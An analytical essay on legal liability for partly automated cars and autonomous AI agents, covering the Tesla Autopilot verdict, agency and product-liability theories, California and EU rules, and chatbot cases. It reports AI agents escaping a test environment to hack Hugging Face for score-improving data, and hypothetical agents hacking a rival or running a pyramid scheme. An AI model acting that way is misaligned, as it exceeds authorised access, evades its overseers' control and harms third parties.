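A civil court can divide liability in a way that a criminal court usually cannot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

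Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver, McGee, had to watch the road. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. A similar defence had worked in an earlier trial over a fatal crash, where the driver had been drinking. But the victims in *Benavides* were bystanders, which was new for a case of this kind, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial because a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective even though McGee had been careless.

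In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims, according to CBT News.

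In February 2026, the judge refused Tesla's request to set the verdict aside. Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in a brief supporting Tesla that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

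That last point is weak by itself, because a jury can think both that McGee contributed more to the crash and that Tesla behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The appeals court may well disagree with the jury on the separate question of whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough under Florida law.

*Benavides* also limits the rule that liability follows the duty to watch. McGee was liable because he had that duty, but Tesla was liable too. A maker can be liable for a dangerous design while the driver is still fully in charge, so the maker's liability can begin well before the driver's ends.

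### Good enough to stop watching

The hardest period for drivers is when a car drives well enough that they stop paying attention, but the law still requires them to watch. The NTSB says people are "very poor" at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails.

A better car can even crash more often for this reason. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year in one of three cars:

| The car needs rescuing every | Rescues needed in a year | Share the driver misses | Missed rescues in a year |
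| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 miles | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| 1,000 miles | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| 10,000 miles | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

The figures are invented, but they show how the middle car could be the most dangerous. The last car is the safest, yet its driver is 30 times as likely as the first car's driver to miss any given emergency. If all three are Level 2 cars, the law requires the same attention from each driver.

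Drivers in this position face prison as well as claims for damages. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system.

One argument for making manufacturers bear more of the liability is that they can do more about inattention than drivers can. A manufacturer can install a camera that checks where the driver is looking, or stop the system from working on unsuitable roads. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers find better ways to detect when drivers were not engaged and to alert them. After Tempe, Uber took two precautions that it could have taken before Herzberg died. It put a second person back in its test cars and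 installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies have asked the Eleventh Circuit not to create a duty for carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Such a duty could leave a carmaker unsure which precautions are enough, and might discourage it from selling driver assistance that prevents more crashes than it causes. But if following industry custom were always a sufficient defence, carmakers could avoid liability for leaving out a cheap attention monitor as long as none of their competitors installed one.

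Another worry is that drivers will watch the road even less if somebody else pays. To address this, the law could require the maker or an insurer to compensate the victims while still letting prosecutors charge a driver who watched television. The case for having the maker pay is strongest when the driver's mind wandered, because the driver did not choose this and the maker could expect it to happen to ordinary people. McGee chose to reach for his phone, but a maker can expect some drivers to do that too.

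Governments can also make it harder for drivers to misunderstand their duty to watch. From 7 January 2027, British marketing may use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" only for cars that the government has officially recognised as able to drive themselves, Simmons & Simmons report. "Autopilot" is not a restricted word, but the Act also makes it an offence to mislead people into thinking that a car can safely drive itself without a person watching, whatever words the seller uses.

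## Who is liable when a software agent acts on its own?

British road law will specify when a driver stops being liable for a self-driving car, but there is no equivalent rule for software agents. Courts mostly have to apply older rules about carelessness, employees, products and animals, under which different people can be liable for the same harm.

Suppose Nadia manages online sales for a chain of camera shops. The chain uses an AI agent from an outside developer, and she tells it to raise revenue by the end of the month. Without asking her, the agent breaks into a rival's computers, copies its customer list and corrupts its order records. Between spending on repairs and lost sales, the rival loses £40,000. Nadia is the user and the chain is the deployer.

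### Four ways to charge someone with the agent's act

A negligence claim depends on who was careless. The chain may have been careless if it gave the agent unrestricted internet access and nobody monitored it. The developer may have been careless if its tests had shown the agent hacking when given vague goals. Nadia was not careless in giving her instruction unless she had some warning that the agent might do this. English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, so the rival might not recover damages for its lost sales even if a defendant was careless.

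The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the likely harm multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose the chain could confine the agent to its own accounts for £2,000 a year. If the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a £40,000 loss, the expected harm is £400, so the chain can reasonably omit the precaution. A more capable agent might be half as likely to break in anywhere but able to do £4 million of damage. The expected harm is then £20,000, so the chain should pay for the precaution. A deployer may therefore need to take more care with a more capable agent, even if it misbehaves less often.

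The law of agency and employment offers a second route to liability. If a human employee had hacked the rival to increase sales, the chain might well be vicariously liable, as Ines's hospital would be for her negligence. Employees make their own decisions, so autonomy alone doesn't protect the employer. But software is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong for which the chain could be liable. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should nevertheless treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* also favours agency law, adapted case by case because nobody can foresee every complication.

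According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the deployer authorised the agent's conduct. For example, an instruction to raise revenue doesn't obviously authorise a break-in. Agency law could also make the software's supplier liable alongside the company that uses it. An American court let discrimination claims proceed on this theory against Workday, which sells employers a tool for screening job applicants.

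Product liability would let the rival claim damages from the developer without proving carelessness, if the agent was defective and the law treated it as a product. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, so claimants may sue under both strict product liability and negligence. For example, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes claims for defective design and failure to warn under each.

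The fourth route would copy the law on animals. In English common law, the keeper of a dangerous wild animal, such as a bear, was liable for injuries it caused even if he had taken every precaution. The keeper of a dog was liable without fault only if he knew it was dangerous. These rules don't cover software, but a legislature could extend them. The chain would have to pay under the rule for bears, however careful it had been. The rival would have to show, under the rule for dogs, that the chain or the developer knew the agent was prone to breaking into computers.

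### California removes a defence

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which lawyers usually call AB 316 after the bill that created it. If the camera chain were in California, neither it nor the developer could defend against the rival's claim by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

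Barring defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously has a limited effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with this argument and noted that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude all evidence of how an AI system behaved. The final law lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

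The developer therefore cannot argue that the agent acted alone, but can argue that a careful developer would not have expected a break-in. Matthias's point about unpredictable machines can still help a defendant in California, although the defendant must persuade a court that this particular harm was unforeseeable.

### Europe changes what a claimant must prove

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

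A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Developers are also liable for defects caused by their updates or by a failure to supply necessary security updates. Under these rules, the developer of the care-home robot that injured Tom could not escape liability merely because the robot had learned to pull too hard after delivery.

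The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is difficult when only the developer can see how the system works, so a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the developer then has to disprove it. The developer's best defence when a system behaves unpredictably is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can restrict this defence.

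The directive would not help the rival in Nadia's case, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim only for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A customer could claim if the agent had deleted their family photographs. Member states have until 9 December to write these rules into their own law. If a state is late, an injured person there cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

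Another European proposal, the AI liability directive, might have helped the rival. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it would have made negligence claims easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the rival would have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law.

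The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI and the law in July 2025. It warned that autonomous systems might cause harm for which no person is liable, and it raised the option of giving some of them legal personality but didn't recommend it. The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have already passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws prevent the rival from suing the agent, but they don't determine whether the chain or the developer should pay instead.

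### Companies and what their chatbots say

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, to buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

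In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from "a static page or a chatbot".

Schneier sees the decision as a possible precedent for holding companies to a duty of care over their chatbots. But it came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the decision does not show that a careful company would have to pay for every mistake its chatbot makes.

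Schneier reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries shown with its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

There are good reasons to reject this defence. As the summaries become more accurate, users have less reason to check any one of them. Checking also does little for people whom a summary defames, because they cannot make strangers check it before believing it. Google's AI, for example, falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. His lawsuit in Ontario is continuing.

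Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and over five trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes that every search produces a summary. But even if only one search in ten produced one, and Google cut the error rate to 0.1%, there would still be about 16 wrong summaries a second. Google can hardly call such errors unforeseeable, even if it cannot predict which summaries will be wrong.

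### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both companies had chosen to use an AI system to give information to the public. Liability is harder to assign when an agent does something its developer never meant it to do outside a test.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports an allegation that about 700 agents took part and were looking for data that would improve their scores. Like Nadia's agent, they had a legitimate goal and chose an illegal way to pursue it. But OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so it could not blame a careless customer.

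The legal response began with a demand for evidence. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to keep everything relating to the break-in. Three lawsuits in California followed:

- On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under the state's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access, and no damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".
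- In November, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over this and other incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also seeks court orders.
- On 16 November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

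These cases are at an early stage, and Hugging Face has not joined LASST's case. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face instead asked OpenAI for its agents' records and for $100 million to fund cyber defence. The request for records shows why the European disclosure rules matter, since a victim can see only what an agent did on the victim's own systems, while the company running the agent has a fuller record.

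The lawsuits will probably depend heavily on foreseeability, which AB 316 leaves open. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's claim that OpenAI's staff caused the access knowingly or through wilful blindness. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests. If Bonta can prove this, it will matter little that nobody predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. A company that tests hacking agents with reduced safeguards has good reason to expect any that escape to hack someone.

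Criminal liability is harder to establish because the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish wrote in *AI Gone Rogue* (August 2026) that no court had yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system breaks in. They suggest using the Act's provision on reckless damage, since OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and left the test environment with a link to the outside. But that provision covers someone who *intentionally* enters a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. Being reckless about whether agents might escape is not obviously the same as intending them to enter Hugging Face's computers.

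Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction after his self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. Morris did not intend the damage, but he did intend his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to stay inside the test. The case would be a much better precedent against someone who deliberately released a hacking agent and then lost control of it.

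### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard have proposed sorting agents roughly as medieval English law sorted animals. That law held owners responsible for dangerous dogs, tolerated wild foxes and had wolves killed, as Farrar explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026). The Harvard proposal sorts agents by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. The examples below come from Weinstock's interview in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

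| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario. By the proposal's own criteria, though, OpenAI's agents were escaped pit bulls, because they were dangerous and hard to control but it is now known who built and ran them.

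Weinstock thinks true wolves could appear if agents delegate to other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can connect the last one to a person. He also worries about agents that keep running after their task is over, which he compares to stray dogs. One of his remedies is for agents to carry identification of their owners, like a dog collar. A bank's website could refuse entry to any agent without it, and a shop could let such agents browse but not buy. He also suggests a form of incorporation that would let agents sue and be sued, which raises the problems with AI personhood discussed earlier.

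The collar is the more promising remedy, especially if the owner also has to carry insurance. The comparison with wolves could be harmful if it suggested that nobody should pay for the damage an escaped agent does. Unlike the wolves, every agent was made or started by somebody. If people could avoid liability by losing track of their agents, they would have less reason to keep track of them.

### People who don't know they are helping

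An agent can also commit crimes through human helpers. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register a company and organise meetings. The user returns weeks later and is shocked. Agents can already hire people through the platform RentAHuman, where one listed task was to bring a Pepsi to a man at a club in Barcelona.

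Criminal law has long dealt with people who unknowingly help to commit a crime. In an old English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The wife was an "innocent agent", and the court convicted Saunders of murder. Under this doctrine, whoever planned the crime is guilty. In Krook's example, the planner is a machine, which the law does not regard as having a mind. The user intended nothing illegal, the developer did not foresee the scheme, and the helpers may have known nothing, so Krook concludes that there may be nobody to convict.

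A user who orders an agent to commit a crime is easier to convict. Krook thinks the user is also guilty of any worse crime the agent goes on to commit, if he foresaw it as a possibility. But since the Supreme Court decided *Jogee* in 2016, English law has treated foresight only as evidence that the user intended to encourage the worse crime.

Krook proposes new offences for users, helpers and developers, some of which would require no proof of intent. Such an offence could be reasonable for a developer who releases an agent to millions of people. It would be unfair to someone who earned £20 delivering a parcel and could not have found out what it was for, and would make that person a moral crumple zone. An offence of ignoring obvious warning signs would be fairer.

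### Does autonomy shift the liability?

Greater autonomy usually weakens the case against the user. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes three situations: the user treats the agent purely as a tool, the user plans with it, or the agent drifts into harmful conduct by itself. If Nadia orders the break-in, she is liable however sophisticated the agent is. If she and the agent plan the campaign together, her liability depends largely on what she understood when she approved each step. If the agent starts hacking without her knowledge, the rival would have to show that she instructed or supervised it carelessly.

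How greater autonomy affects the deployer's liability depends on whether courts compare the agent to an employee or to an independent contractor. Employers are generally liable for the wrongs of their employees but not for those of independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do a job. A highly autonomous agent looks more like a contractor, but courts have good reason to treat it like an employee, because the rival can usually sue a contractor, who has money or insurance, and cannot sue the agent. Treating the agent like an employee would leave the chain's liability unchanged. In negligence, the chain's liability may even grow, because giving an agent more freedom calls for better limits and closer monitoring.

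The chain and the developer can agree by contract which of them will pay, but PYMNTS notes that such agreements do not bind consumers or regulators. They would not bind the rival either.

The developer's liability is the most likely to grow. When an agent chooses its own methods, its conduct depends more on how the developer trained and restricted it and less on the user's instructions. Courts are then more likely to attribute harm to a defective design, particularly in Europe. *Law-Following AI* proposes designing agents to obey the law. If this proves practical, selling an agent that lacks such a design may come to look careless.

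The developer's strongest remaining argument is that it could not have foreseen what the agent would do, but each publicised incident weakens this argument. A developer that sold Nadia's chain its agent in June 2026 might have persuaded a court that it had no reason to expect an attack on an outside company, but this would have been much harder if the sale had come after July.
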